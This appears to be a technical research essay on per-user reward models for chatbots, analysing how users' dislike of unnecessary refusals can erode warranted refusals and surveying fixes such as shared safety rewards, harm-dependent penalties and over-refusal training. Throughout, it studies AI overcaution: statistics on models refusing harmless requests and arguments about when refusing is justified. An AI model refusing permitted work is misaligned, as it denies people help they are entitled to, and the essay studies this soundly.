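Asking a user to pick the best of four responses reveals little about why they disliked a refusal. Suppose a user's rewards for the responses to a benign request are 0 for a flat refusal, 0.8 for an explained refusal, 1.6 for partial help and 2.5 for full help. If the Bradley–Terry formula extends to four options in the usual way, the probability of each pick is proportional to e raised to its reward. The user then picks full help 60% of the time, partial help 24%, the explained refusal 11% and the flat refusal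 5%. Most picks would only confirm that people like answers, as Zheng and colleagues' participants did. A ranking of all four is more informative, since it amounts to three successive choices, but it takes longer.

Collecting this feedback takes less work if the options leave out full help. The same user would then pick partial help 61% of the time, the explained refusal 27% and the flat refusal 12%, and each pick bears on how the chatbot should decline. The developer can also use these options for harmful requests, because nobody has to write the dangerous answer. The picks show which wording the user minds least when the chatbot does refuse, but they don't determine γ, because the refusal margin compares refusing with complying and the user never sees a compliant response. The developer also needs to check the partial help before including it, since its writers may have left in more detail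 than they intended.

ChatGPT's 2023 interface came close to this with almost no extra effort. When a user regenerated a response, the interface showed a prompt to rate the new one as better, the same or worse. If the first response happened to be a flat refusal and the second an explained one, the user's click measured ω. A developer could arrange such comparisons on purpose.

### One sentence of comment

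Users often explain what was wrong without being asked. Liu and colleagues sort messages that follow a response into five types of feedback, including rephrased requests, corrections that explain how to fix an error, and requests for information the response left out. If a user replies to a refusal with "I meant a program on my laptop," the trainer can see that the chatbot misunderstood. A rephrasing alone is weaker evidence, because people who want harmful help also try again, as Kireyev's data suggest.

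Users can specify in a comment which cases their feedback applies to, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The difficulty is getting a model to apply the feedback only to those cases. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes C3PO, a four-step method that starts from one sentence of feedback, such as a request to answer specific Python questions with code only.

1. GPT-4 lists categories of requests to which the sentence could apply. The experiments used 32.
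2. GPT-4 writes in-scope requests, where the feedback applies ("Write a basic Queue class in Python"), and near-scope requests, which look related but should not be affected (whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing). A third set, the out-of-scope requests, comes from a public collection and has nothing to do with the feedback.
3. The language model that received the feedback responds to all of them. For in-scope requests, it then revises its response to follow the feedback, which gives a preference pair with the revised version preferred.
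4. The researchers fine-tune the language model with a combined loss:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁·L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂·L_SFT(near-scope).

The first term is direct preference optimisation on the revised pairs. The other two are supervised losses, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, that train the model to reproduce its original responses. Each piece of feedback had 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope examples.

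Stephan and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of the feedback and GPT-4 wrote the other half. GPT-4 also graded most of the responses. The first score in the table is how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (ideally 1), and the second is how much its behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply (ideally 0).

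| Method | Follows feedback in scope | Changes outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether the feedback applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on the revised responses | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original responses outside the scope | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference optimisation on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
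| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The paper's summary reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralisation. Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO scores 0.35 (about 70%) lower outside the feedback's scope, and it follows the feedback 17% less well where it applies. The scores outside the scope are averages of absolute changes, so random variation between responses inflates them somewhat.

For per-user reward models, the row on in-scope pairs alone is the most worrying. In this test, training on only those pairs changed behaviour more outside the scope than inside it. A person who rates only refusals of benign requests supplies the same kind of data, with examples of the wanted change but none showing where it should stop.

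Suppose the user with the frozen program writes, "Don't refuse when I ask how to kill a process, nobody gets hurt." The in-scope set would contain harmless technical requests with alarming words. The near-scope set would contain harmful requests with the same vocabulary, such as how to kill the processes on a company's server to knock it offline. Holding the model to its old refusals on the near-scope set supplies the information about γ that the ratings lack. C3PO changes the chatbot's language model, so a version for reward models would have to keep the base reward model's scores fixed, which the developer would do when fitting the model.

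The user's one sentence does not set this boundary alone, however, because GPT-4 determined which requests counted as near-scope. γ would therefore reflect GPT-4's judgement of harm more than the user's. That may be acceptable, or even desirable, for a safety boundary, but γ would then not be a personal preference. The language model that generates the data may also refuse to write realistic harmful requests. And C3PO preserves the chatbot's old behaviour whether or not it was right, including any answers to harmful requests.

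Stephan and colleagues describe feedback on things like length, metaphors and emojis in emails. A complaint about a refusal could be harder to apply, because whether it extends to another request depends on the possible consequences of answering, which may not be clear from the request's wording.

Training produces a separate set of weight changes for each comment. In tests on ten pairs of comments, adding the two sets together worked about as well as using each alone. If this holds for refusals, a developer could store the weight changes from a complaint about refusals separately and remove them later without disturbing the user's other preferences.

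### A harmful request chosen on purpose

The most direct way to learn γ is to ask the user. After a user has rejected a few refusals, the system can show them a harmful request and ask whether the chatbot should decline it. The table adds different numbers of harmful pairs, in which the user prefers the refusal, to the worked example, in which the same user rejected the refusal in 100 benign pairs.

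| Harmful pairs rated | Margin on harmful requests | Estimated chance that the user prefers refusal there | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | 35% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 66% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 74% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 83% | 0.20 |

One rating on a harmful pair brings the margin back to about zero, and ten recover most of the base model's margin of 2. Collecting ten through normal use would take a very long time, so choosing the request deliberately saves the user a lot of work. The 100 benign ratings still outweigh these ten, but the developer could give the harmful pairs extra weight.

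The system cannot display a working answer to a harmful request, so the user has to judge a description, such as "the chatbot writes the fake bank message". A deliberate question also puts the user in the position of HH-RLHF's paid annotators, who were more favourable to refusals of such requests than Chatbot Arena's voters. This helps if the developer wants to know what the user endorses on reflection, but it introduces error if the aim is to predict the user's next thumbs down.

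The answer may also apply only narrowly, since someone who agrees that a chatbot should not write fake bank messages has said little about weapons or drugs. As with δ, how far γ spreads from one kind of harm to others depends on the reward model's features. An unprompted question about fraud may also puzzle or offend a person who only wanted to close a program.

### Correcting what the model has inferred

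The last kind of feedback lets users see and change what the model inferred from their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues' "weights to words" method first finds a small set of named dimensions for a subject, then uses them to learn each person's preferences.

To find the dimensions, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a pair. A clustering step condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high end. For movies, the dimensions include emotional depth and action intensity. A language model then compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the comparisons into scores. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores. A person's choice can then be described by how far the two options differ along each named direction.

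After each choice, the person sees the three dimensions on which the options differed most, with statements of what the choice suggests. In one version the person keeps or removes each statement. In the other, the person moves it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The average of these edits for each dimension forms a vector θ̄, and the person's weights θ minimise

−Σ log σ((2y − 1)·u·θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖².

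Here y records which option the person chose and u is the difference between the options along the named dimensions. The first term fits the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. The developer sets the strengths λ and μ.

Two preregistered experiments tested the method, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and the other with 449 people choosing movies. Each person made 20 choices. A third of the participants saw no statements, a third could keep or remove them, and a third used the scale. Accuracy figures are changes in percentage points, measured on choices left out of the fit.

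| Comparison | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, movies | Preference for the edited profile, dilemmas | Preference for the edited profile, movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random ones, no edits | +8.1 | +6.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Keep or remove, against no edits | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Five-step scale, against no edits | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the −0.7. The largest gains came from the named dimensions, before any edits. The edits added less, and helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, as is normal for refusals. With the keep-or-remove version on movies, people clearly preferred the profile that included their edits, although it predicted their choices no better. So a user's approval of a statement like "you dislike unnecessary refusals" doesn't confirm that the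 model behind it is right.

Neither experiment concerned refusals. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the first stage to chatbot responses, but only offline, and the dimensions captured 6% of the variation between options, compared with 15% to 17% in the other subjects. The dimensions they name for chatbot responses, such as conciseness, structure and depth, do not include refusing.

If refusing were one of the dimensions, the method could make carry-over worse. A user who has just rejected the refusal about the frozen program might see the statement "you aren't into refusals" and accept it as fair. That would reinforce a blanket dislike the user never meant to express. The system would have to offer a narrower statement, such as "you dislike refusals of harmless requests", and have a separate dimension for refusing harmful ones.

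With such a dimension, an edit can determine γ even without any rating of a harmful request. Take the user with 100 benign pairs and a δ of −2.62, and suppose the user's edits indicate that the dislike applies only to harmless requests, which sets the target for γ at 2.62. Since no rating affects γ, its fitted value is the target times μ/(λ + μ). If λ and μ are both 1, γ is 1.31 and the margin on harmful requests is 0.69 instead of −0.62. If μ is 4, the margin is 1.48. The developer decides how much weight the user's statement gets, and the user has made no choices that could correct it if it is wrong.

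The median session took about 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for movies, including practice and questions at the end. Few people would put in that much effort for a chatbot, though they might correct one sentence on a settings page.

### Text summaries and rubrics

Some reward models describe the user in text from the start. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model that summarizes each user's preferences and past conversations. The reward model uses the summary to score responses, and the two models are trained together. Nam and colleagues report 11% to 77% better accuracy than a standard Bradley–Terry model. They also point out that people can read the summaries, which gives users some control.

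Such a system could record the frozen-program complaint as "dislikes refusals of harmless requests" or shorten it to "dislikes refusals". There seems to be no published test of which one these systems write. If training rewards summaries for predicting the user's choices, it does little to preserve the qualifier "of harmless requests", because both sentences predict the choices on benign requests equally well. This is the same problem as the missing gradient for γ, but in a text summary. However, the summariser is a language model that can read the refused requests and recognise that all of them were harmless. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that language models usually give sensible reasons when asked to explain a choice in text. A summariser may therefore add the qualifier from general knowledge.

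The reward model also has to apply the sentence correctly. Stephan and colleagues put the feedback in a small model's prompt and explicitly told the model to apply it only where relevant, but its behaviour outside that scope still changed by 0.50. A 2026 model would probably do better, though even a well-scoped summary could still lower the score of a warranted refusal.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, object to fixed rules about a user for a related reason. A short list of rules misses that a person may want brief replies while driving and expressive ones at other times. For every request, their reward model writes a new description of the user and a new scoring rubric, then grades the responses against the rubric. They report an average gain of 2.31% on benchmarks for personalised reward models, and a further 3% from sampling several rubrics and adding the scores of similar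 users.

Because the model writes a new rubric for each request, it has a chance to recognize that a request is harmful. A rubric for the ex-partner's messages could reward declining, even for a user who has rejected many refusals. One training stage should also help, because a judge model rewards rubrics that cover the user's explicitly stated preferences. A complaint about only certain refusals therefore has some chance of keeping that limit in the rubric. The final stage, on hard examples, drops this reward and trains only on whether the preferred response scored higher.

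To limit the length of the history, Zhang and colleagues give the model a random sample of the user's past pairs, which may leave out the relevant ratings. If a user has 103 pairs, three of which favour refusing a harmful request, a sample of ten has a 73% chance of including none of the three. A developer could avoid this by always including the pairs on harmful requests. Borrowing scores from similar users adds another uncertainty, because people who complain about refusals of questions about frozen programs may look similar in the data to people who complain about refusals of questions about other people's phones.

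Text has the advantage that a developer can inspect it. They could search the summaries for "refus" and count how many say which refusals the user disliked. They could also remove the sentence about refusals and score matched requests again to measure how much it changes the margins.

### A reason is the user's own judgement

All these methods rely in some way on the user's word, and a person who wants harmful help will also call the refusal unnecessary. The person who asked how to read an ex-partner's messages in secret may sincerely believe that the chatbot should have helped. The ratings would not identify this person either, because motive hardly affected ratings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

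In Pasch's data on Chatbot Arena, about a quarter of the ethical refusals that lost were responses to requests that the moderation tool flagged, though the tool is only a rough guide to harm. If voters had ticked "Refused when it should have helped" for every ethical refusal that lost, a trainer who treated each tick as proof of an unnecessary refusal would teach the reward model to penalise a good number of warranted ones.

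The table illustrates how well richer feedback can distinguish the four users from earlier, who all rejected the same refusal. It lists their likely responses to each kind of feedback. These are guesses, and real people would be less consistent.

| Feedback | Wanted to close a frozen program | Minded the one-line reply | Wanted an ex-partner's messages | Marks down anything but an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
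| Ticked reason | Refused when it should have helped | Used the wrong tone | Refused when it should have helped | Refused when it should have helped |
| Choice without full help | Partial help | Explained refusal | Partial help | Partial help |
| Comment | "I meant a program" | "No need to be so short" | "We still share an account" | "Just answer" |
| Should the chatbot write the fake bank message? | No | No | No | Yes |
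| Edit to "dislikes refusals" | Adds "of harmless requests" | Adds "without a reason" | Adds "of harmless requests" | Leaves it as it is |

The ticked reason alone identifies the user who minded the tone, and the question about the fake bank message identifies the one who wants no refusals at all. The person with the frozen program and the person with the ex-partner respond alike in every row except the comment, where the second gives an excuse that may or may not be true. Asking about a request more like the ex-partner one, such as secretly reading a colleague's messages, might distinguish them. But people can object to others doing what they want to do themselves, and a user who guesses the question's purpose can tailor the answer to it.

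These two users differ in how harmful their requests are, so the developer has to judge harmfulness independently of the user's feedback, with a written policy, a classifier or both. For requests judged harmless, richer feedback can then show whether the user disliked the refusal itself or its tone, and how strongly. The contrasting request also shows whether a user shares the developer's view of which refusals are warranted.

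Feedback on requests judged harmful is still worth keeping, because the independent judgement can be wrong, as Zhao and colleagues' detector sometimes was. One user's complaint about the refusal of such a request is weak evidence, since the user may have wanted harmful help. If hundreds of unconnected users tick the same reason on the same kind of request, someone should review the policy or the classifier. Any correction should go into the shared model, so that it benefits everyone.

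## Fitting the model so that warranted refusals keep their reward

Many users never give more than a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses. A developer who has only these ratings can still change how the fit uses them. The developer can:

- personalise only chosen attributes
- relabel or remove pairs in which the user chose a harmful answer
- add shared pairs on harmful requests to every user's data
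- make the refusal penalty depend on a harmfulness score
- add a shared safety reward to the personal one

In the worked example, the base model's refusal margins are −1 on benign requests and 2 on harmful ones, and the user rejects the refusal in 100 benign pairs. An ordinary fit lowers the harmful margin to −0.62.

### Personalising only chosen attributes

A developer can decide in advance which tastes the model may learn from a user. Movva and colleagues did this with the named features that their method finds in preference pairs. Their model for annotator a is

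P(a prefers A to B) = σ(α + (β + oₐ)·z + cℓ),

where z holds the differences between the responses on each feature, ℓ is the difference in length, β holds the weights that all annotators share, and oₐ holds the annotator's personal offsets. The fit can change only the offsets that the developer has chosen, and the others stay at zero. A penalty keeps the free offsets small, and it is weaker for features on which annotators disagree more.

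They estimated β from annotators with fewer than 100 ratings, then fitted offsets for the more active annotators on 1 to 16 conversations each, personalising only the preference for paragraphs or lists. This improved predictions on the annotators' other conversations by up to 1.1% in AUC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A few conversations gave larger gains when they were chosen because their two responses differed most on this feature.

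To protect warranted refusals, the developer would leave the offset for refusing at zero. The margins in the worked example would then stay at −1 and 2 however many refusals the user rejected. Of the five options, only this one has a published test on individual people. But that test concerned formatting, and its dataset had no refusal feature, so it does not show how much accuracy a developer would lose by holding the weight on refusals fixed.

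A permitted attribute can affect refusals. Most refusals are short paragraphs, while many answers are lists. In Movva and colleagues' data, the weight on paragraphs varied between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.42. Suppose a refusal and a list-style answer lie two standard deviations apart on this feature. For a user who likes lists one standard deviation more than average, every refusal margin falls by 0.84 and the harmful margin ends at 1.16, even if that user never rated a refusal.

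The approach is harder to apply to reward models without named features. For each user, Cai and colleagues fit only the weights on shared base rewards, so a developer could hold some of those weights fixed. But their training does not tie refusals to any particular base reward, so the developer would first have to find out which base rewards affect the refusal margin.

Holding the refusal weight fixed also means that users' complaints about unnecessary refusals have no effect. In the worked example this does little harm, because the base model already scores the answer higher on benign requests. With the overcautious base model described earlier, which had a margin of 1 on the frozen program, the user would keep seeing that refusal. The developer would have to correct it in the base model, which makes sense if most users dislike such refusals.

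### Relabelling or removing pairs

Some votes directly reward harmful answers, and a developer can change them before training. Movva and colleagues sorted the Chatbot Arena pairs by the strength of their refusal feature and flipped the labels where it was strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They then trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

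Without flipping, the model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 flips, this rose to 46.2%, so the model was still wrong on more than half of them. The paper's summary gives the gain as 37%, but it is 37 percentage points. The model's accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

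The experiment used the pooled votes of many people, so it does not show what relabelling would do for one user. Suppose the user in the worked example also rated three harmful pairs and chose the answer each time. The harmful margin is −1.39 if the developer keeps these pairs, −0.62 if it removes them, and 0.67 if it flips them. If the user has no such pairs, there is nothing to relabel, and the benign ratings alone bring the margin to −0.62. Relabelling therefore addresses the votes of users who wanted harmful help. It reduces carry-over only because the flipped pairs happen to supply the missing examples of warranted refusals.

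Removing every pair that contains a refusal is simpler but can leave other harmful preferences in the data. Arena voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual descriptions, and this preference did not change when Movva and colleagues removed the 8.8% of pairs with an explicit refusal. Presumably it also appeared in pairs where both chatbots answered and one gave a more sexual response.

The developer also needs to know which refusals were warranted. Movva and colleagues' feature does not separate these from unnecessary ones, so flipping a label can reward an unnecessary refusal. They report one safety score, which does not show whether this happened. A flipped label no longer matches what the user chose, so the developer should keep the original votes for checking the model's predictions.

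### Shared pairs on harmful requests

The worked example goes wrong because the ratings leave γ, the adjustment for refusing harmful requests, undetermined. The developer can fill this gap with the same set of harmful pairs for every user, each labelled in favour of the refusal:

loss = loss on the user's pairs + ρ × loss on the shared pairs.

With ρ = 1, ten shared pairs have the same effect as ten ratings by the user, and the harmful margin ends at 1.55. With 30 pairs the margin rises to about 2.4, above the base model's 2, because every label favours refusal and the fit keeps widening it.

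The developer can avoid overshooting by holding the scores near the base model's instead of supplying labels, much as C3PO holds a chatbot to its old responses. The extra term is (κ/2)·(M_u − M₀)² on harmful requests. In the worked example the change in the harmful margin is δ + γ, and minimising the loss over γ gives

carry-over = 1 / (1 + κ).

With κ = 9, carry-over is 0.1 and the harmful margin is 1.78. Carry-over stays at 0.1 as the user adds ratings, whereas a fixed number of labelled pairs loses influence. Like C3PO, the term preserves the model's existing mistakes.

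A third way to use the shared pairs is to correct each training step. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, developed such a correction to stop safety training from damaging a model's reasoning. Applied to per-user fitting, with g_u as the gradient from the user's ratings and g_s as the gradient from the shared pairs, the corrected gradient is

g̃_u = g_u − [min(0, g_u·g_s) / ‖g_s‖²]·g_s.

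The formula changes nothing unless the two gradients conflict, in which case it removes the conflicting part. In the worked example, the user's ratings lower δ and leave γ unchanged, while the shared pairs raise both equally. The corrected step lowers δ and raises γ by the same amount, so the harmful margin does not move. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for requests like those in the shared set. In Sun and colleagues' setting, the correction raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 90.6% to 93.1%. Nobody seems to have tried it on a per-user reward model.

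### Which shared pairs to choose

Research on over-refusal in shared language models gives some guidance on which requests the shared set should contain. It deals with the opposite problem, in which models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace unnecessary refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains an ordinary request for help with a video, and training links both to refusal. They used GPT-4o to strip the harmful content from the training requests and called what remained refusal triggers. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 4% of these triggers. After training only on refusals, it refused all of them. With some general harmless examples added to the training, it refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of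 versions reworded to be much less similar.

They then compared two sets of harmless training examples with helpful answers, one with about 22,000 general instructions and the other with 248 examples made from the triggers.

| Requests | Before safety training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming (OR-Bench-Hard), refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| School mathematics problems, refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
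| Harmful (SorryBench), not refused | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

The matched examples prevented far more unnecessary refusals with about a hundredth of the data, though the model also refused fewer harmful requests. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the figures don't show how useful or dangerous the answers were.

For a per-user reward model, the result suggests choosing shared harmful requests that resemble the benign ones the user rated. A user who complained about the frozen program would get a pair about crashing a company's server, which is more likely to help the model separate the two kinds of refusal than a pair about weapons. Such a pair helps little with topics it does not resemble, so the shared set also needs to cover a wide range of topics. There seems to be no published test of this reversed version.

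Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that training a model to give a response to request x also raises the probability of that response to another request x′, roughly in proportion to K(x′, x). K measures how similarly the two requests act on the model's weights, and it plays the same role as d_b·d_h in the earlier formula for carry-over. The paper found high values of K between toxic requests and harmless look-alikes, and ordinary safety training hardly changed them.

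Their remedy is to train the model to distinguish harmless look-alikes from toxic requests before safety training. Using 250 look-alikes and 500 toxic requests, they trained the model's activations at an intermediate layer to be similar within each group and different between groups, giving the most weight to the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. They froze the layers above that one. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the harmless requests after safety training, up from 34% without the extra stage. The share of safe responses to toxic requests was 94% with the extra stage and 95% without it. Adding the same 250 look-alikes to the ordinary training data instead raised the share of harmless requests answered to only 53%.

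The separation somewhat reduced general ability. Accuracy on one knowledge test fell from 47% to 44%, and an automatic judge preferred the resulting model's responses to the ordinarily trained model's only 46% of the time. A developer could apply a similar stage to the base reward model once, before fitting any user. If it reduced the overlap between unnecessary and warranted refusals, every later fit would have less carry-over, including fits for users whose data contains no harmful pairs. Lu and colleagues tested language models, so it is still unknown whether this works for reward models.

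### A refusal penalty that depends on harmfulness

The developer can also build the conditional reading into the formula. Let h(x) be a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how harmful the request is. The personal reward becomes

r_u(x, y) = r₀(x, y) + δ·R(y)·(1 − h(x)),

and the refusal margin becomes M₀(x) + δ·(1 − h(x)). The user's dislike of refusals applies in full when h = 0 and not at all when h = 1. With a perfect score, carry-over is 0 without a single harmful pair.

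Any score will be wrong for some requests. Suppose it is always 0 or 1 and is wrong for 10% of requests of each kind. Ten of the user's 100 benign pairs then have a score of 1 and do not affect δ. The other 90 give δ = −90·σ(δ − 1), so δ ≈ −2.54.

| Request | Share of its kind | Margin before | Margin after | Estimated chance that the user prefers refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, scored as benign | 90% | −1 | −3.54 | 3% |
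| Benign, scored as harmful | 10% | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| Harmful, scored as harmful | 90% | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Harmful, scored as benign | 10% | 2 | −0.54 | 37% |

One harmful request in ten now has a negative margin, almost as low as after an ordinary fit, although the average harmful margin of 1.75 and carry-over of 0.11 look safe. In the earlier best-of-16 system, the user would see a compliant answer to about 5.6% of harmful requests, compared with 56% after an ordinary fit.

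How the score represents uncertainty matters as much as how often it is wrong. If it gives 0.9 to every harmful request and 0.1 to every benign one, carry-over is again 0.11, but the margin on every harmful request is 1.73 and none changes sign. A harmful request with a base margin of 2 then keeps a positive margin as long as its score is above about 0.27. Developers should therefore use the graded score rather than round it to 0 or 1. This helps only if wrong scores fall near the middle of the range, since a wrong score close to 0 or 1 does the same damage as before.

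An error rate of 10% may be optimistic. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had language models of four sizes check responses for simple features, such as an apology. Average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. Judging the harmfulness of a request is probably harder. Zhao and colleagues' detector missed up to 45% of the harmful requests that a model had mistakenly answered.

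The harmfulness score also tends to be wrong on the requests where errors matter most. A harmful request that sounds innocent may get both a low harmfulness score and a low base margin. If the base margin on the misjudged requests is 0.5 instead of 2, the fitted margin is −2.04. The score is likely to be too high for the alarming but harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse, so many of the user's complaints would have no effect.

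A limit on δ reduces the damage from a confident mistake and has little downside in the worked example. If the developer keeps δ at or above −1.5, the benign margin is still −2.5, and a misjudged harmful request with a base margin of 2 keeps a margin of 0.5.

### Adding a shared safety reward

The last option leaves the personal reward as it is and adds a safety reward s that is the same for everyone:

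r_total(x, y) = r_u(x, y) + w·s(x, y).

The refusal margin rises by w times the difference between the safety scores of refusing and complying. If this adds 3 on harmful requests, the user's refusal margin on those requests goes from −0.62 to 2.38.

This structure is older than the work on per-user models. In 2024 Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a reward model only on helpfulness comparisons and added a rule-based reward:

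R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Each φ is a grading language model's probability that a statement such as "refuses", "judgmental" or "complies" is true of the response. Written policies determine whether the ideal response to a request is a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or an answer. The researchers fitted the weights w on synthetic responses so that the total reward ranked them according to the policy. They needed only 518 hand-labelled responses, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

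The resulting chatbot scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. The chatbot trained on human ratings scored lower because it refused too much. Mu and colleagues also report that their rules improved two kinds of reward model that a developer may start from, overcautious ones and ones that sometimes favoured unsafe answers.

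A developer who replaced R_helpful with a per-user reward would need to check the weights w, because they suit the scale of the shared reward and the personal penalty has no fixed limit. In the worked example, δ reaches −5 after about 2,000 benign ratings, or about 200 if the regularisation penalty is a tenth as strong. A δ of −5 cancels the base margin of 2 and the safety reward of 3 combined.

A safety reward learned from the same users' ratings would not be reliable. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) splits each person's reward into an individual part and a part that everyone shares, r = r_user + r_share, and treats safety as the shared part. The paper notes that this split is not unique. The method also assumes that all users share the safety constraints, but Arena's voters clearly did not reward warranted refusals. Their shared reward would include a dislike of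 refusals. Han and colleagues instead trained a separate safety reward model on comparisons that experts had labelled for safety violations. But its training requests were adversarial and had harmful intent, so such a model may learn to reward any refusal of an alarming request.

For that reason, recent methods for shared models also reward the right response to harmless look-alikes. When training reasoning models on harmful requests, Sun and colleagues reward them for assessing the risk, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and offering useful safe advice. On harmless look-alikes, they reward the model for concluding that the request is safe, answering in line with that conclusion, and being helpful. They call these rewards verifiable, although the scores are GPT-4o's judgements, based on guidelines written for each request. Adding the rewards for look-alikes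 lowered unnecessary refusals from 47.7% to 22.3%, averaged over three benchmarks, and safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* also treats the two kinds of request separately. On harmful requests, the model is rewarded for exploring unsafe interpretations in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. On harmless requests, it is rewarded for helpfulness. When the researchers applied the combined reward to the whole output, the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless requests, where it made the answers less helpful. They fixed this by applying each reward only to the part of the output it concerned. They report that the resulting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the best balance between safety and unnecessary refusals among open models of its size. Per-user fitting could fail in the same way as the first version,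 because a reward meant for one kind of request can change the model's behavior on the other, even when the two are rewarded separately.

In both methods, the researchers sorted the training requests into harmful and harmless in advance. A per-user system that uses best-of-n sampling on live requests has to judge whether each request is harmful as it arrives, and its mistakes have the same effect as a wrong harmfulness score. If the safety reward misses a harmful request, the margin on that request is again −0.62.

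A developer can also multiply the scores instead of adding them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a response gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1, and a safety score of 0 makes the reward 0. Suppose the personal score replaces the helpfulness score, and the user's model gives 0.9 to a harmful answer and 0.05 to a flat refusal with a safety score of 1. If the answer's safety score is 0, its reward is 0 and the refusal's is 0.05. If the answer's safety score is 0.1, its reward rises to 0.09, which is higher than the refusal's. Multiplication therefore protects the refusal here only when the answer's safety score is very close to 0.

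The paper also counts a response as helpful if it offers a safe alternative. If the user's model gives 0.4 to a refusal that does this, the refusal easily scores highest in both cases. Personalising how the chatbot declines can help warranted refusals keep their reward, since the user has less reason to dislike them.

### The same user under each option

The table shows the harmful margin for the user in the worked example after 100 and 300 benign ratings. The user has rated no harmful requests.

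| Option | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | −0.62 | −1.45 |
| Weight on refusing held fixed | 2 | 2 |
| Relabelling | −0.62 | −1.45 |
| Ten shared pairs | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| Scores held near the base model's, κ = 9 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Harm-dependent penalty, score correct | 2 | 2 |
| Harm-dependent penalty, score wrong | −0.54 | −1.37 |
| Shared safety reward of 3, harm detected | 2.38 | 1.55 |
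| Shared safety reward of 3, harm missed | −0.62 | −1.45 |

The two options that judge each request protect most harmful requests fully and leave the rest almost unprotected. Shared pairs and held scores partially protect every request that the model represents similarly to those in the shared set, whether or not a classifier would recognise it as harmful. Because these weaknesses differ, combining the two types should leave fewer gaps than strengthening either one. For example, a developer could use a graded harmfulness score and hold the margins on a shared set near the base model's.

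Apart from the test on formatting, there seems to be no published test of these options with a per-user reward model. The over-refusal methods of Mu and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and the competing-rewards paper all train one chatbot for everyone, so they are most directly useful for improving the base model. If the base model refuses fewer harmless requests, users will have fewer refusals to reject, and less dislike will carry over to warranted refusals.

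### Users with a legitimate need

All these options treat a refusal that is warranted for one user as warranted for all. A toxicologist may need to know which dose of a compound is lethal, or how a poison escapes detection in a standard blood test. A chatbot has good reason to refuse these questions from an anonymous person, but refusing the toxicologist hinders legitimate work.

Suppose the toxicologist rates 100 benign pairs like the user in the worked example and also rejects 20 refusals of professional questions, where the base margin is 2. An ordinary fit gives these questions a margin of about −2.55, so the model correctly predicts that the toxicologist rarely wants a refusal. With a fixed refusal weight or a correct harmfulness score, the margin stays at 2 and the estimated probability that this user prefers refusal at 88%. Relabelling is worse, because it turns the 20 complaints into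 20 preferences for refusal and raises the margin to 2.1.

The ratings cannot justify an exception, because a poisoner would reject the same 20 refusals. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an employer or a professional register. *Palette* (2026), a framework for authorised relaxation of safety rules, describes the exception using two sets of requests, those that the general rules permit and those that are legitimate for a particular user. Requests in both sets are safe, requests only in the user's set are allowed for that user, and everything else is disallowed, including requests that are harmful whoever asks. For the toxicologist, questions about lethal doses might be in the user's set, but requests for help contaminating a water supply would not be.

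A developer could add such an exception to the harm-dependent penalty. Let a_u(x) be 1 if user u has authorisation for the topic of request x and 0 otherwise, and let ε be a separate adjustment for those topics:

r_u(x, y) = r₀(x, y) + R(y)·[δ·(1 − h(x)) + ε·a_u(x)·h(x)].

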